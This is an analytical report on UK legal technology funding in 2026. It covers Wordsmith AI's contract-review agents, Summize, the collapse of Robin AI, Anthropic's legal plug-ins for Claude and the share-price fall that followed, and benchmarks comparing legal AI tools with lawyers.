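Before a salesperson shows a possible customer an unreleased product, the two companies need a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep certain information secret. In many companies, the salesperson emails the legal team and waits for someone to open the message.

With Wordsmith, the salesperson can ask in Slack, a workplace messaging service. If the customer will sign the company's standard NDA, the software fills in a template the lawyers have already approved. But this customer insists on its own version, so the salesperson uploads the file to the conversation.

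An AI agent identifies the document, rates its risk and finds the relevant playbook (the legal team's rules on which contract terms the company accepts). If the document needs a lawyer, the software also chooses one. Wordsmith says two full-time employees at its customer Remote used to direct thousands of requests by hand. Remote's lawyers now answer a daily Slack message with red, yellow or green to show how busy they are, and the software uses their answers and calendars to share out the work.

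In this example, the playbook allows a confidentiality duty that lasts up to three years and binds both sides. The duty in the customer's draft lasts ten years and binds only the salesperson's company. The software marks both problems, explains them in plain English and writes replacement wording into the document. It also finds an unlimited promise to pay the customer's losses, which the playbook requires a lawyer to handle.

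The lawyer receives the marked-up draft, decides what to do about the unlimited promise and approves the reply. If the customer sends back another version, the software checks only the changes. It keeps a record of the requests, drafts and decisions, including who made each decision and why.

| Step | What the software does | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Collects requests from Slack, email, Microsoft Teams or a form | An employee makes the request |
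| Triage | An agent classifies the request and rates its risk | Lawyers set the categories beforehand |
| Comparison | An agent checks the clauses against the playbook | Lawyers write the playbook |
| Redrafting | An agent proposes new wording | A lawyer approves it, unless the team has automated this type of request |
| Referral | Sends difficult points to a lawyer with an explanation | The lawyer decides |
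| Record | Logs each step | Lawyers can inspect the log |

Wordsmith's software has no step that a lawyer must always approve. Its *Legal intake that runs itself* describes a "co-pilot" mode, which holds each response until a lawyer approves it, and an "autopilot" mode, which handles chosen types of request from start to finish. On its contract review page, Wordsmith says routine agreements need no lawyer. A cautious team could keep everything in co-pilot mode but would save less time.

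Autopilot doesn't quite fit LawtechUK's claim that investors prefer technology that improves legal workflows to technology that replaces them, because lawyers no longer read every contract, though they still write the rules.

### Where mistakes could get through

Triage is the most important step for safety because it determines whether a lawyer sees the document. If a company put 2,000 NDAs a year through autopilot and the software wrongly rated 1% of them as low-risk, 20 bad agreements would go out without a lawyer reading them. Wordsmith hasn't published an error rate, so the 1% is only an illustration.

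The playbook can also have gaps. An NDA might include a promise not to hire the other company's employees, which has little to do with secrecy. If the playbook has no rule about hiring, software that checks the NDA against it might miss the promise, though a lawyer would probably notice it.

Once a lawyer approves an answer, the software can reuse it for similar questions, according to Slack. This saves a lot of repetition, but if the answer is wrong or the law has changed, many employees may act on it before anyone asks the lawyer again.

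Wordsmith's best reply is that many employees already don't wait for a lawyer. It cites a survey in which 67% said they bypassed the legal team. For those employees, an automated check is probably better than none, even if it misses things a lawyer would catch. The argument is weaker at a company where lawyers read every contract.

### Spending less on outside law firms

McNairn argues in *Wordsmith AI* (Delaney, 2026) that in-house lawyers have a simpler reason than law firms to work faster. They earn a salary and can't bill anyone for extra time, whereas many outside firms charge by the hour. Delaney wrote the article for Microsoft, whose cloud service Wordsmith uses.

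Wordsmith's *In house legal upgraded* gives three reasons why companies hire outside law firms: manpower, deep specialism and "cover". The company says its agents provide manpower and cover. The agents can plausibly do some of the routine research, drafting and contract review that an overloaded team would otherwise send out.

It is more doubtful whether Wordsmith can protect a company as a law firm does. A client can sue a law firm for negligent advice, and the firm's insurance may pay. Wordsmith points to its record of every action an agent takes, which would help a company show how it reached a decision but would not give it that protection.

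Faster NDAs may do little to cut law firm bills, since many companies already handle NDAs in-house. They mainly save the in-house lawyers' time and stop sales from stalling. To cut legal bills substantially, Wordsmith's customers have to bring larger pieces of work back from law firms.

The most detailed customer evidence comes from Belron, the vehicle glass company that owns Autoglass and Safelite. It tested the software in October 2025. According to Wordsmith's *Belron's story*, the company saved more than $100,000 on outside lawyers in the first phase, and lawyers spent about 70% less time on the tasks Belron evaluated.

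A later survey suggests a much smaller effect on the whole working day. In Wordsmith's *How to deploy legal AI across an enterprise team*, Belron's lawyers and paralegals reported saving an average of 90 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour day. Users who could estimate the reduction in outside costs put it at $10,000 to $20,000 each, while 20% of users reported no savings. These are the users' own estimates, and Belron didn't report a comparison with similar lawyers without the software.

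Belron's lawyers also didn't all start using the software regularly at once. In the pilot, 94% of participants used it every day. After the wider launch in January 2026, Belron first aimed to get every licensed user to do something useful with it once a week. Use grew quickly, to 6,843 interactions in March, but the heaviest users still accounted for about 61% of it.

McNairn's largest claim is that one customer cut its spending on outside lawyers by more than $10m in a year. Delaney doesn't name the customer or say how much it spent before. It is also unclear how much of the cut came from the software, since a company that hired more in-house lawyers would also need fewer outside ones.

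Other figures are harder to use. Slack, which promotes Wordsmith as a partner, reports that some customers reduced contract review time by 85%, but doesn't name them or explain the measurement. Wordsmith says its Slack product cuts repetitive legal queries by 80% across customers. Its closest example is Preply, a language-tutoring company, but Preply's figure measures the time spent answering repeat questions from its sales team, which fell by "up to" 80%, rather than the number of questions.

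DataSnipper, an audit software company, ran a full pilot before buying Wordsmith. Its head of legal, Nikolaj Hutten, uses the software as a first step in reviewing contracts and says in Wordsmith's *Inside DataSnipper's modern legal team* that it "doesn't replace legal judgment". Hutten gives no figures, but he describes a believable way for a careful lawyer to use the software.

### Growth without a revenue figure

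Wordsmith says its revenue grew 14-fold in a year, but it hasn't disclosed the figures. Revenue could have risen from $500,000 to $7m, or from $2m to $28m, and the risk of investing $70m would be very different in each case. Highland Europe's *Wordsmith Raises $70m to Bring Legal Work Back In-House* (2026), which announces the Series B, doesn't give a valuation either.

The number of customers grew much more slowly than revenue. Wordsmith has more than 500, including BT, Canva and the bank Starling. It already claimed hundreds in June 2025, according to Index Ventures' *Wordsmith AI raises $25m series A to deploy AI agents*. Even if "hundreds" meant only 200, the number of customers rose about two and a half times, so the average customer must now pay between five and six times as much. Customers may like the product enough to buy far more of it, or many early customers may have been paying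 very little.

Buyers would also want to know how often the software misses a dangerous clause or sends a risky contract down the automatic route. The closest measure in the Belron results is an average "competency score" of 4.7 out of 5. Wordsmith doesn't explain who gave the scores or how mistakes affected them.

### One company and Scotland's share

Wordsmith's round accounts for almost all of Scotland's 23% share of the first-half total, so other Scottish legal tech companies must have raised very little. If Wordsmith had its headquarters in London, London's share would have been about 82% instead of 59%.

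Wordsmith also accounts for essentially all of Scotland's 2.7% share of the 2024 total, which was about £3.8m. *Legal technology horizon scanning* (Blacklaws, 2024) lists Wordsmith as raising £3.94m that year, slightly more than the whole Scottish figure, probably because of rounding or exchange rates. So the rise from 2.7% to 23% essentially reflects the difference in size between Wordsmith's seed round and its Series B.

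The comparison also leaves out 2025, when Scotland led funding outside London. Szaniszlo reported that Encompass, another Scottish company, raised £17.79m in the second half of that year. Wordsmith's $25m Series A was worth about £19m. If LawtechUK counted both rounds in Scotland, they made up about 19% of the 2025 total, and most of the increase in Scotland's share came before 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
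|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland's share of investment | 2.7% | At least 19% (estimate) | 23% |
| Scottish investment | £3.8m | At least £36m (estimate) | £52m |
| Wordsmith's rounds | £3.9m | About £19m | £52m |

Two companies raised large rounds in 2025, which is somewhat better evidence of a Scottish industry than one company doing so in 2026, but still weak evidence. Legal Futures' *Investment in UK lawtech hit £140m last year* quotes the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, praising Scotland's "impressive growth in investment" in 2024, but that growth apparently consisted of Wordsmith's seed round.

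The regional figures also don't show where companies spend the money. Wordsmith hasn't said how many of its new employees will work in Edinburgh. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Wordsmith’s US$70 Million Series B* (2026) calls the company Wordsmith AI Inc., which suggests an American parent company. LawtechUK counts companies founded in the UK, so the round belongs in its total even if the parent is American.

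That total contains a discrepancy over the three large deals. Orbital and Lawhive each announced about £44m and Wordsmith £52m, which adds up to £140m, but Hilborne reported about £156m for the three. Scotland's share suggests that LawtechUK recorded Wordsmith's round correctly. If it mistakenly entered one of the two $60m rounds as £60m, that would explain the £16m difference almost exactly. Alternatively, one of the companies may have raised money that it didn't announce.

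### The falling share for documents and contracts

Wordsmith's main product fits LawtechUK's category for documents and contracts. That category's share of investment fell from 67% in 2024 to 47% in the first half of 2026, even though the amount rose to about £107m. If LawtechUK counted Wordsmith's whole round in this category, that deal made up about half of the £107m.

The other half, about £55m, is slightly more than the category received in an average six months of 2024, so investment in contract tools grew modestly even without Wordsmith. The big rounds for Orbital and Lawhive brought far more money to property and consumer services.

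Some published shares for the category seem to count deals instead of money. Startups Magazine gives documents and contracts 35% of deals in 2024, when the category took 67% of the money. Of the 30 companies funded that year, roughly ten were in the category and shared £94m, while the other 20 shared £46m, so the average contracts company raised about four times as much as the average company in other categories. LawtechUK's figures of 20% for the first half of 2025 and 30% for the second probably also count deals, so comparing them with the 47% for 2026 would suggest a sudden recovery that may not have happened.

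## Summize, the smaller rounds and the companies that missed out

The 14 companies outside the three largest rounds raised about £71m, an average of £5.1m each, which is not much more than the £4.3m average for all companies a year earlier. The three largest rounds, raised by Orbital, Lawhive and Wordsmith AI, account for about nine-tenths of the rise in the overall average to £13.4m.

A fairer comparison also leaves out the biggest deals of 2025. Luminance, Definely and Wordsmith raised about €120m in the first half of that year, according to Tech.eu's *Legaltech funding in H1 2025* (2026). That is roughly £101m, or 87% of the £116.6m LawtechUK recorded, which leaves an average of about £650,000 for each of the other 24 companies. On this estimate, the top three companies took a larger share of funding in the first half of 2025 than the top three did in the first half of 2026, when they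 took 69%.

The estimate assumes that LawtechUK counted all three rounds in full, but its regional figures suggest it may not have. Legal Futures reported that London received 53% of the money in that half, or about £62m. Luminance and Definely, both London companies, together raised about £82m, which is more than that total. If LawtechUK left out Definely, the remaining 25 companies averaged about £1.5m.

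The table covers the last three half-years and excludes every identified round above £15m. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Szaniszlo.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies funded | 27 | 20 | 17 |
| Average per company | £4.3m | £2.1m | £13.4m |
| Rounds above £15m | Luminance, Definely, Wordsmith | Encompass | Orbital, Lawhive, Wordsmith, Summize |
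| Average of the rest | About £0.7m | £1.3m | About £2.6m |

Smaller rounds grew, but they are much smaller than the headline averages suggest. Their combined value also rose, from about £16m to £24m and then £34m, so the average didn't go up just because the smallest companies dropped out. LawtechUK's total for all of 2025 is £30m more than the sum of its two half-year figures, so at least one of the 2025 columns may be too low.

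### Summize and the North-West

Summize, a Manchester company, announced a $50m (about £37m) investment on 27 January 2026, one day after Orbital's round. It was the fourth-largest deal of the half-year and made up more than half of the £71m. Two new investors, the technology specialist Kennet Partners and Federated Hermes Private Equity, joined existing shareholders Maven Capital Partners and YFM Equity Partners.

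Tom Dunlop, Summize's chief executive, was an in-house lawyer at technology companies before he started Summize with David Smith. Chan (2026), in *Summize Raises $50 Million to Accelerate Global Expansion*, writes that the company was founded in 2018 and has American offices in Boston and San Diego.

Summize began with software that summarised contracts and now sells contract lifecycle management software, which handles a contract from request and drafting to signature, storage and renewal. Summize (2026) stresses that the product works inside programs customers already use, including Word, Outlook, Microsoft Teams and Slack. Lawyers therefore don't have to persuade colleagues in other departments to learn another system.

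Suppose a marketing manager receives a contract for design software that costs £40,000 a year. The manager sends it to the legal team from Outlook. A lawyer reads a summary of the main terms and edits the draft in Word, while the manager follows its progress in Slack. After both sides sign, Summize stores the contract and its important dates.

Those dates can matter more than the drafting. The contract runs for a year from 1 March 2026 and renews automatically unless the customer gives 60 days' notice, so the last day to cancel is 30 December, when the manager may well be on holiday. A contract system can send a reminder, unlike a signed copy in somebody's inbox. But if the system recorded the notice period as 30 days instead of 60, the reminder would come too late and the company would owe another £40,000.

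Summize says its annual recurring revenue more than doubled in each of five consecutive years. That would be more than a 32-fold increase, but Summize didn't publish the starting figure. Revenue could have grown from £100,000 to just over £3.2m, or from £500,000 to just over £16m.

The latest figures are slightly lower. In the second half of 2025, recurring revenue was 97% higher than a year earlier and customer bookings were up 92%. Headcount grew 59% over the year, so revenue per employee probably rose by about a quarter, a good sign in a business that could easily hire faster than it finds customers. Its customers include Revolut, AMC Networks and several American professional sports teams.

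Some of the $50m may have gone to existing shareholders who sold shares to the new investors, rather than into the business. The announcement doesn't break the sum down, but the bank Canaccord Genuity advised Summize's shareholders as well as the company.

LawtechUK appears to have counted all of Summize's £37m, which makes up nearly all of the North-West's 17% share, about £39m. The three largest deals account for nearly all of the later-stage total, so LawtechUK must have put Summize in another category, perhaps private equity. After five years of rapid growth, Summize is hardly a start-up, and without it at most £30m of the £227m went to early-stage companies.

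Scotland and the North-West together received 40% of the money, almost all of it through Wordsmith in Edinburgh and Summize in Manchester. Both companies sell contract software to in-house legal teams, and they account for most of what LawtechUK describes as greater regional specialisation. But London's share also rose, from 53% in the first half of 2025 to 59% a year later. Legal tech is still less concentrated in London than UK technology as a whole, in which Young put London's share at 86%.

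### What the smaller companies sell

With Summize counted in full, the other 13 companies raised an average of about £2.6m. The largest of these rounds was probably Avvoka's. Tech.eu's *Legaltech funding in 2026* (2026) lists it as raising €16m, about £14m, in March. Avvoka's software turns a law firm's standard documents into templates, which lawyers use to produce drafts by answering questions about the deal.

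That leaves about £20m for 12 companies, an average of £1.7m each. If an employee costs £80,000 a year, £1.7m pays for 14 people for 18 months. Wordsmith plans to add about 170 people in 2026.

Rounds of this size attract little attention, but LawtechUK highlighted several from 2025, which Legal Futures described:

| Company | Product | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| TrialView | An AI platform for preparing and presenting court cases | £3.1m |
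| GitLaw | AI-generated agreements for start-ups and small businesses, with review by lawyers | $3m (£2.2m) |
| Let's Think | A voice tool that records how senior lawyers reason about difficult decisions | Not given |

Let's Think, the most unusual of the three, wants experienced lawyers to talk through their decisions so that colleagues can learn from them, because these lawyers take much of their knowledge with them when they leave a firm. The London law firm Kingsley Napley is one of its investors. A law firm that invests in a supplier may care more about using the product than about selling its shares at a profit.

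Some consumer services also raised smaller rounds. Valla raised €2.4m (about £2m) in June 2025, according to Tech.eu. That is less than a twentieth of Lawhive's latest round.

LawtechUK classed TrialView's £3.1m round as late-stage venture capital, although the conveyancing firm Alecto raised nearly five times as much in its seed round. Rose reported that Alecto wants to become the UK's leading provider of property legal services in 2027, an ambitious target for a seed-stage company. Investors will evidently make a large first investment in a law firm built around AI, but Alecto's round is an exception.

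### Female founders

Companies with female founders raised only £3.8m in the first half of 2026, after £13.3m in all of 2025, but they make up a much larger share of the industry by number. LawtechUK put them at 17% of UK-founded legal tech companies in 2024 and 20% at the end of 2025. The total grew from 270 to 315 companies over that period, so the number with female founders rose from about 46 to 63. They accounted for more than a third of the industry's net growth, which is probably the encouraging long-term trend LawtechUK meant.

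Female-founded companies did well at getting deals in 2025, but the deals were small. They made up a quarter of the companies that raised money in the first half and 35% in the second, or about 14 of the year's 47. Those 14 raised about £950,000 on average, while the other 33 averaged £5.3m.

The fall in female-founded companies' share of investment in 2026 partly reflects the four largest deals, each of which was too big to be part of the £3.8m these companies raised. They received about 11% of the £34m raised outside those deals. The amount they raised also fell, to 43% below the average six-month total for 2025, though a single £3m round would have closed the gap. It will take several more half-years of LawtechUK data to tell whether the decline is lasting.

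LawtechUK has suggested that its support helps. More than 40% of the female-founded companies that raised money in early 2025 had links to one of its programmes, a figure it cited as evidence for "structured support in levelling the playing field". But nearly half of all companies funded in that period had been through its programmes, so the funded female founders were no more likely than others to have had this help. The programmes may also choose companies that would have found investors anyway.

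### Why Robin AI's funding round failed

LawtechUK's count of completed deals leaves out companies that tried to raise money and failed. Robin AI is the best-documented recent case. Richard Robinson, a former Clifford Chance lawyer, and the machine learning researcher James Clough founded the London company in 2019.

Robin AI reviewed contracts for large businesses. It sold software that worked inside Word, and it also employed lawyers who used the software to do the reviews. Its customers included PwC, KPMG and UBS.

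Robin AI had little trouble raising money in 2024. It raised a $26m Series B early that year, according to 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Is the collapse of Robin AI a one off* (2025), and a second round took the 2024 total above $50m. The investors included Nik Storonsky of Revolut, Tom Blomfield of Monzo and Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK's AI Security Institute. By late 2024 the company had raised at least $61.5m in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026).

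In 2025 Robin AI failed to raise another $50m. It cut about a third of its staff and in October went up for sale on an insolvency marketplace, as City AM revealed in *Nik Storonsky-backed Robin AI seeks rescue buyer after fundraise falls short*. That month the tax authority, HMRC, filed a winding-up petition, which asks a court to close a company over unpaid debts.

The simplest explanation is that Robin AI's sales stopped growing while its losses stayed high. Revenue had doubled to around $10m in 2024, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Robin AI Lays Off Staff as Growth Disappoints* (2025), but the sale listing in late 2025 still gave annual recurring revenue as $10m. City AM reported a latest loss of £12m on annual revenue of about £8m. A source quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Robin AI listed for distressed sale* (2025) called Robin AI's performance "not AI level growth" and said the company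 had too many staff and offices.

Competition probably made growth harder. Artificial Lawyer listed eight kinds of rival for contract review, including in-house lawyers who used a general chatbot and older contract-management companies that had added AI. The larger funds that had moved into legal tech also expected faster growth than the smaller funds before them.

Robin AI also had its own problems. Clough left, and his successor as technology chief stayed less than ten months. A partnership with the Canadian company Dye & Durham took Robin AI into the market for small law firms, although its main customers were large companies.

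Max Junestrand, chief executive of the rival Legora, blamed Robin AI's strategy. He argued in City AM's *Legora CEO* that a young company can't easily run a legal service and a software business together, and that Robin AI was slow to adopt large language models. The second point is doubtful, because Artificial Lawyer described Robin AI as committing fully to Anthropic's models once generative AI arrived.

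Other companies have succeeded in combining legal services with technology. Scissero, which is both a law firm and a technology company, bought Robin AI's legal services business in December 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *The Scissero-Robin AI Deal + Mathias Strasser Interview* (2025) described Scissero as profitable. Strasser, Scissero's chief executive, argued that a law firm has to control its own technology to become much more efficient. Lawhive, which also combines lawyers with software, raised its $60m two months after the Scissero deal.

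About 70 people moved to Scissero, but Robinson and the technology team didn't. Microsoft then hired at least 18 former employees, and Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft hires raft of Robin AI engineers to bolster its Word team* quoted Microsoft as saying it had no plans to buy Robin AI. Together, Scissero and Microsoft took on about half of the 170 staff that City AM had reported. The services clients got a new supplier, but companies that had bought only the software faced a less certain future.

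Summize secured $50m about three months after it became public that Robin AI had failed to secure the same sum. Both companies sold contract software to in-house legal teams, so investors hadn't given up on that market. The clearest difference between the two was that Summize's recurring revenue had nearly doubled in a year. Neither company disclosed a valuation, and Wordsmith's announcement didn't give one either. The omission therefore can't be a very reliable warning sign, though 3 Geeks and a Law Blog treated it as one in Robin AI's case.

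Robin AI raised at least £38m across two rounds in 2024 and was up for sale the following year. If LawtechUK counted both rounds, the company accounted for more than a quarter of the programme's record £140m total for 2024.

Its break-up is also a reason to be careful with LawtechUK's claim that the 12 acquisitions of 2025 were a sign of growing investor confidence. Some owners sell because a buyer offers a good price, but others sell because they have run out of money, and a count of acquisitions includes both.

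### Fewer deals across UK technology

Funding also rose across UK technology while the number of deals fell. There were 490 rounds in the first half of 2026, down from 543 in the second half of 2025, according to Young, and the average round doubled from about $15m to $31m.

The number of legal tech companies that raised funding also fell between the same two half-years, from 20 to 17. That is a drop of 15%, compared with 10% for all technology rounds, but one more funded company would have removed the difference. LawtechUK emphasised the fall from 27 to 17, which looks steeper because it starts from an unusually busy half-year.

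Funding for legal tech and for UK technology as a whole also grew at almost the same rate over 12 months. UK technology companies raised $7.8bn in the first half of 2025, according to Startups Magazine's *London dominates as UK tech raises $7.8Bn in first half of 2025*, so the 2026 figure was 96% higher. Legal tech investment rose 95%. The pound rose against the dollar in between, so the wider market grew a little less in pounds, but most of legal tech's growth was still in line with it.

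The main difference from the wider UK technology market is that legal tech funding was more concentrated in a few large deals. The three largest UK technology rounds, for the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs, the data centre builder Nscale and the self-driving company Wayve, made up about a third of all the money raised, while the top three in legal tech made up more than two-thirds. The wider market also offered more to new companies, with seed funding up 128% to $1.8bn.

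A few large deals normally dominate legal tech investment, in other countries as well as the UK. Legal tech companies worldwide raised $2.34bn in 103 deals in the first quarter of 2026, and three companies received most of it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Funding*. In Europe, the ten largest rounds made up 94% of the money raised in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 96% in the first half of 2025. Law360 reported that LawtechUK expects investors to become even more selective.

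While other parts of UK technology raised money strongly, investment in fintech (financial technology) fell by about two-thirds to £1.8bn in the first half of 2026, its lowest level in a decade, according to KPMG's *UK fintech funding drops to a decade low* (2026). Fintech companies that used AI did better than the rest, and the three largest legal tech deals all went to companies that sell AI or build their services around it.

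## Anthropic's legal plug-in and competition from larger rivals

On 30 January 2026, four days after Orbital announced its funding round, the American AI developer Anthropic released a legal plug-in for its model Claude. The plug-in reviewed contracts, sorted NDAs and tracked compliance, which is much of what Wordsmith AI sells. The following Tuesday, shares in the world's largest legal publishers fell by more than 10%.

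The plug-in was one of 11 for Claude Cowork, a program that lets Claude work on files in a folder on the user's computer. Goodman reports in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies described the plug-in as effectively a set of prompts that form a playbook. Anyone could download the prompts and use them with another company's model.

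An in-house lawyer with 40 NDAs from suppliers, for example, could ask Claude which ones need attention. Claude would open and sort the files using the plug-in's instructions on what to look for, and the lawyer would read the risky ones. According to DIGIT, Anthropic said the plug-in didn't give legal advice and that licensed lawyers should review its output.

Michael Kennedy, who leads legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that none of this was technically new. But most legal AI had been available only to large organisations, whereas anyone could try the plug-in. Those who did could see that such a tool was easier to build than some vendors were relying on.

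### The fall in share prices

The table combines figures from Goodman and DIGIT for the fall on and around 3 February.

| Company | Main business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services for consumers and small businesses | Nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Legal research and software | 15–18% |
| RELX | Owner of LexisNexis | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and professional information | 13% |
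| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data and markets | 13% |
| Sage | Accounting software | 10% |
| Pearson | Educational publishing | Nearly 8% |
| Experian | Credit reports | 7% |

Half of these companies have little to do with law. Investors were selling shares in companies whose data or software they thought AI might replace, and Anthropic had released plug-ins for other business functions on the same day as the legal one.

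Legal work brings in roughly half of Thomson Reuters' revenue, which was $1.46bn in the latest quarter. In *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, Marchese (2026) saw the plug-in as a threat mainly to the company's workflow software, a major source of growth, and less to its large legal database. The company's shares had lost nearly half their value over 52 weeks, so the plug-in sped up a decline that had already begun. RELX was heading for its biggest one-day fall since 1988, according to *Claude Cowork AI Agent Deepens Software Sector Selloff*, but its shares had also been falling for a year.

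Goodman puts the loss across Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology shares at more than $285bn in five trading days. That total must include many other software companies, because a 20% fall would produce a loss that large only if the legal companies had been worth over $1.4tn beforehand.

Share prices partly recovered on 24 February, when Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to DocuSign, LegalZoom and other business software. LexisNexis added the legal plug-in to its own AI product the same day. Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5%.

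LegalZoom's shares kept falling, from $10.22 to $6.71 by 6 May, a drop of 34%, according to Killacky (2026) in *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact*. Killacky says this is because a self-service legal website is the easiest kind of business for the plug-in to replace. Thomson Reuters and RELX, by contrast, own databases that a set of prompts can't reproduce.

### What AI developers released next

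Anthropic's next release, on 12 May, was much larger, with 12 plug-ins for areas such as employment, privacy and corporate law, and more than 20 connectors, which let Claude use other companies' software. Each plug-in begins with an interview about the legal team's playbooks, attitude to risk and rules for escalating problems, according to LawSites' *Anthropic goes all in on legal* (2026). Claude also works inside Word and Outlook, as do Summize and Wordsmith.

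The connectors make suppliers, customers and competitors hard to tell apart. Thomson Reuters rebuilt its main legal AI product, CoCounsel Legal, on Anthropic's technology, and Claude can now use CoCounsel through a connector. Harvey, an American legal AI company that uses Claude, also has a connector, as does Definely, one of the London companies that raised a large round in 2025.

Other developers followed:

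| Date in 2026 | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Microsoft | A Legal Agent inside Word |
| August | Google | More tools for lawyers in Gemini Enterprise |
| 17 September | OpenAI | Astra for Law, a legal version of its GPT-6 Astra model |
| 17 November | OpenAI | An updated Astra for Law, which every ChatGPT Enterprise customer can ask to use |

Microsoft's agent is the most direct threat to contract software because lawyers already do much of their work in Word, as Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech* points out. Microsoft had earlier hired engineers from the failed start-up Robin AI for its Word team.

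OpenAI put Boehmig, a founder of the contract software company Ironclad, in charge of a new legal business. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents the product as a foundation for law firms and legal tech companies to build on, and names Harvey and its Swedish rival Legora among the companies that will be able to use it. Sizov (2026) reports in the Ukrainian article *OpenAI запускає платформу штучного інтелекту, що зацікавило користувачів з юридичних фірм* that Astra for Law includes an index of American cases, statutes and regulations. The index would be less useful to British lawyers, which gives UK companies some protection as long as OpenAI doesn't add English law.

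### The case that general AI will absorb legal products

Many legal AI start-ups pay for access to another company's model, then add instructions, an interface for lawyers and a way to organise the steps of a job. They had assumed that the model's developer would stay neutral. Bob Ambrogi, the legal journalist who runs LawSites, argued in a passage Goodman quotes that Anthropic was now bundling all of these layers itself and selling directly to customers.

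This could hurt a start-up in two ways. Suppose it charges £100 a month for each lawyer and pays £20 of that to the model's developer. If the developer adds a similar tool to a subscription the customer already has, the start-up has to persuade the customer to pay £100 for whatever its own product does better. If the developer doubles its fee, the start-up keeps £60 per lawyer instead of £80. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers will collect the "rent" from the legal products built on their models.

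Better models may also reduce the need for the extra checks that specialist products provide. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggests that legal AI is of limited use on its own below a certain level of reliability but immensely powerful above it. Once a general model passes that level for a routine contract, customers have much less reason to buy a product whose main advantage is catching the model's mistakes.

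If this argument is right, general models should do as well as legal products on the same tasks. Simple contract tools should lose customers or cut their prices, and investors should become reluctant to fund them.

### The reply from Blacklaws and investors

LawtechUK's chair, Christina Blacklaws, drew the opposite conclusion. She told Legal Futures that the companies that raised money in 2025 were building the specialist knowledge, structured data and professional oversight that AI needs to be reliable in legal practice. When a general platform enters the market, she said, demand for tools that make it safe "doesn't diminish; it grows". Beth Fellner, who led LawtechUK's programme at Legal Geek, said the real opportunity lay in supporting legal expertise rather than replacing it.

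If this view is right, legal products should keep a clear lead over general models where the law is local or the documents are difficult. Customers should pay for both, and specialists should continue to raise money as the models improve.

Of the advantages this side names, specialist data is the most secure. Kennedy thought the plug-in made a cheap contract tool with generic prompts harder to sell, but still expected Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis to survive because they own so much legal content. Kennedy saw more of a threat to their growth than to their survival.

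Links to other systems were a good defence in January but a weaker one by May, after Anthropic had built more than 20 of its own. Legora's Max Junestrand argued that a plug-in is very different from a platform on which hundreds of legal teams work together. That may well be true for a large law firm, which has to keep clients' files apart and control who sees them, but a company with two in-house lawyers has much less need for such controls.

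Professional oversight protects a business most when the business takes responsibility for the work. Law Fairy, which the SRA authorised as a law firm in February, uses generative AI to talk to clients but relies on fixed, pre-checked rules to reach the legal result. When a matter needs judgement, it prepares a case file for a traditional firm. Anthropic, by contrast, tells users to have a lawyer check Claude's analysis.

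Wordsmith is the most exposed of the three companies that raised most of the record £227m. Anthropic's plug-ins now check contracts against a team's own playbook, which leaves Wordsmith to compete on assigning work, keeping records and answering colleagues in Slack. Orbital is less exposed because it has geometry software and years of work on property documents. Lawhive could gain from better general models, since it sells the finished legal work and can use whichever model is cheapest.

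Investors in the largest foreign companies are also betting on much more than the modest improvements to existing workflows that LawtechUK says investors prefer. Arun Mathew of Accel, which led Legora's March round, said work was "quickly shifting to end-to-end workflows run by agents". He expects software to do whole jobs, with lawyers checking the result.

### How much of the £227m came after the plug-in

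Continued investment is not good evidence for Blacklaws's view, because the 2025 deals Blacklaws cited all came before the plug-in, as did many of those in the first half of 2026. Orbital and Summize had already announced their rounds. Lawhive announced its round two days after the crash, but its investors had almost certainly agreed the terms by then. Together the three raised about £125m, or 55% of the £227m.

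Wordsmith's £52m raise is the best test of whether investors thought legal tech start-ups could compete with Anthropic. It came four months after the first plug-in and three weeks after Anthropic's much larger May release, and Wordsmith sells the kind of contract review that Anthropic had started to offer. Index Ventures and Highland Europe evidently thought Wordsmith could compete. But Index had already backed the company twice and had a stake to protect, so its decision is weaker evidence than a new investor's would be.

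### Tests of legal products, general models and lawyers

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. It tested four legal products: Harvey, CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Law firms supplied more than 500 samples of real work, covering seven tasks such as summarising documents, answering questions about them and marking up contracts. Vals scored the answers automatically. The lawyers in the control group received the work as ordinary client requests and didn't know they were part of a study, according to LawSites' *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025).

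The AI products did better overall than the lawyers at analysing documents and extracting information. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts, scoring 79.7%, and at research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings. They scored 70.1% on the EDGAR research, and Oliver, the only product entered, scored 55.2%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Xira reported that the products were six to 80 times faster than the lawyers.

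These scores are mostly of historical interest because Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt CoCounsel, and Harvey now uses GPT-6 Astra, which came out 19 months after the report. Vals also left out general chatbots, so the study couldn't show whether the legal products were better than the models they were built on.

Vals made that comparison in October 2025, giving 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Answers were scored on whether they were correct, supported by valid legal sources and clear enough to send to a client. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) lists Paul Weiss, Reed Smith and Paul Hastings among the firms that helped write the questions.

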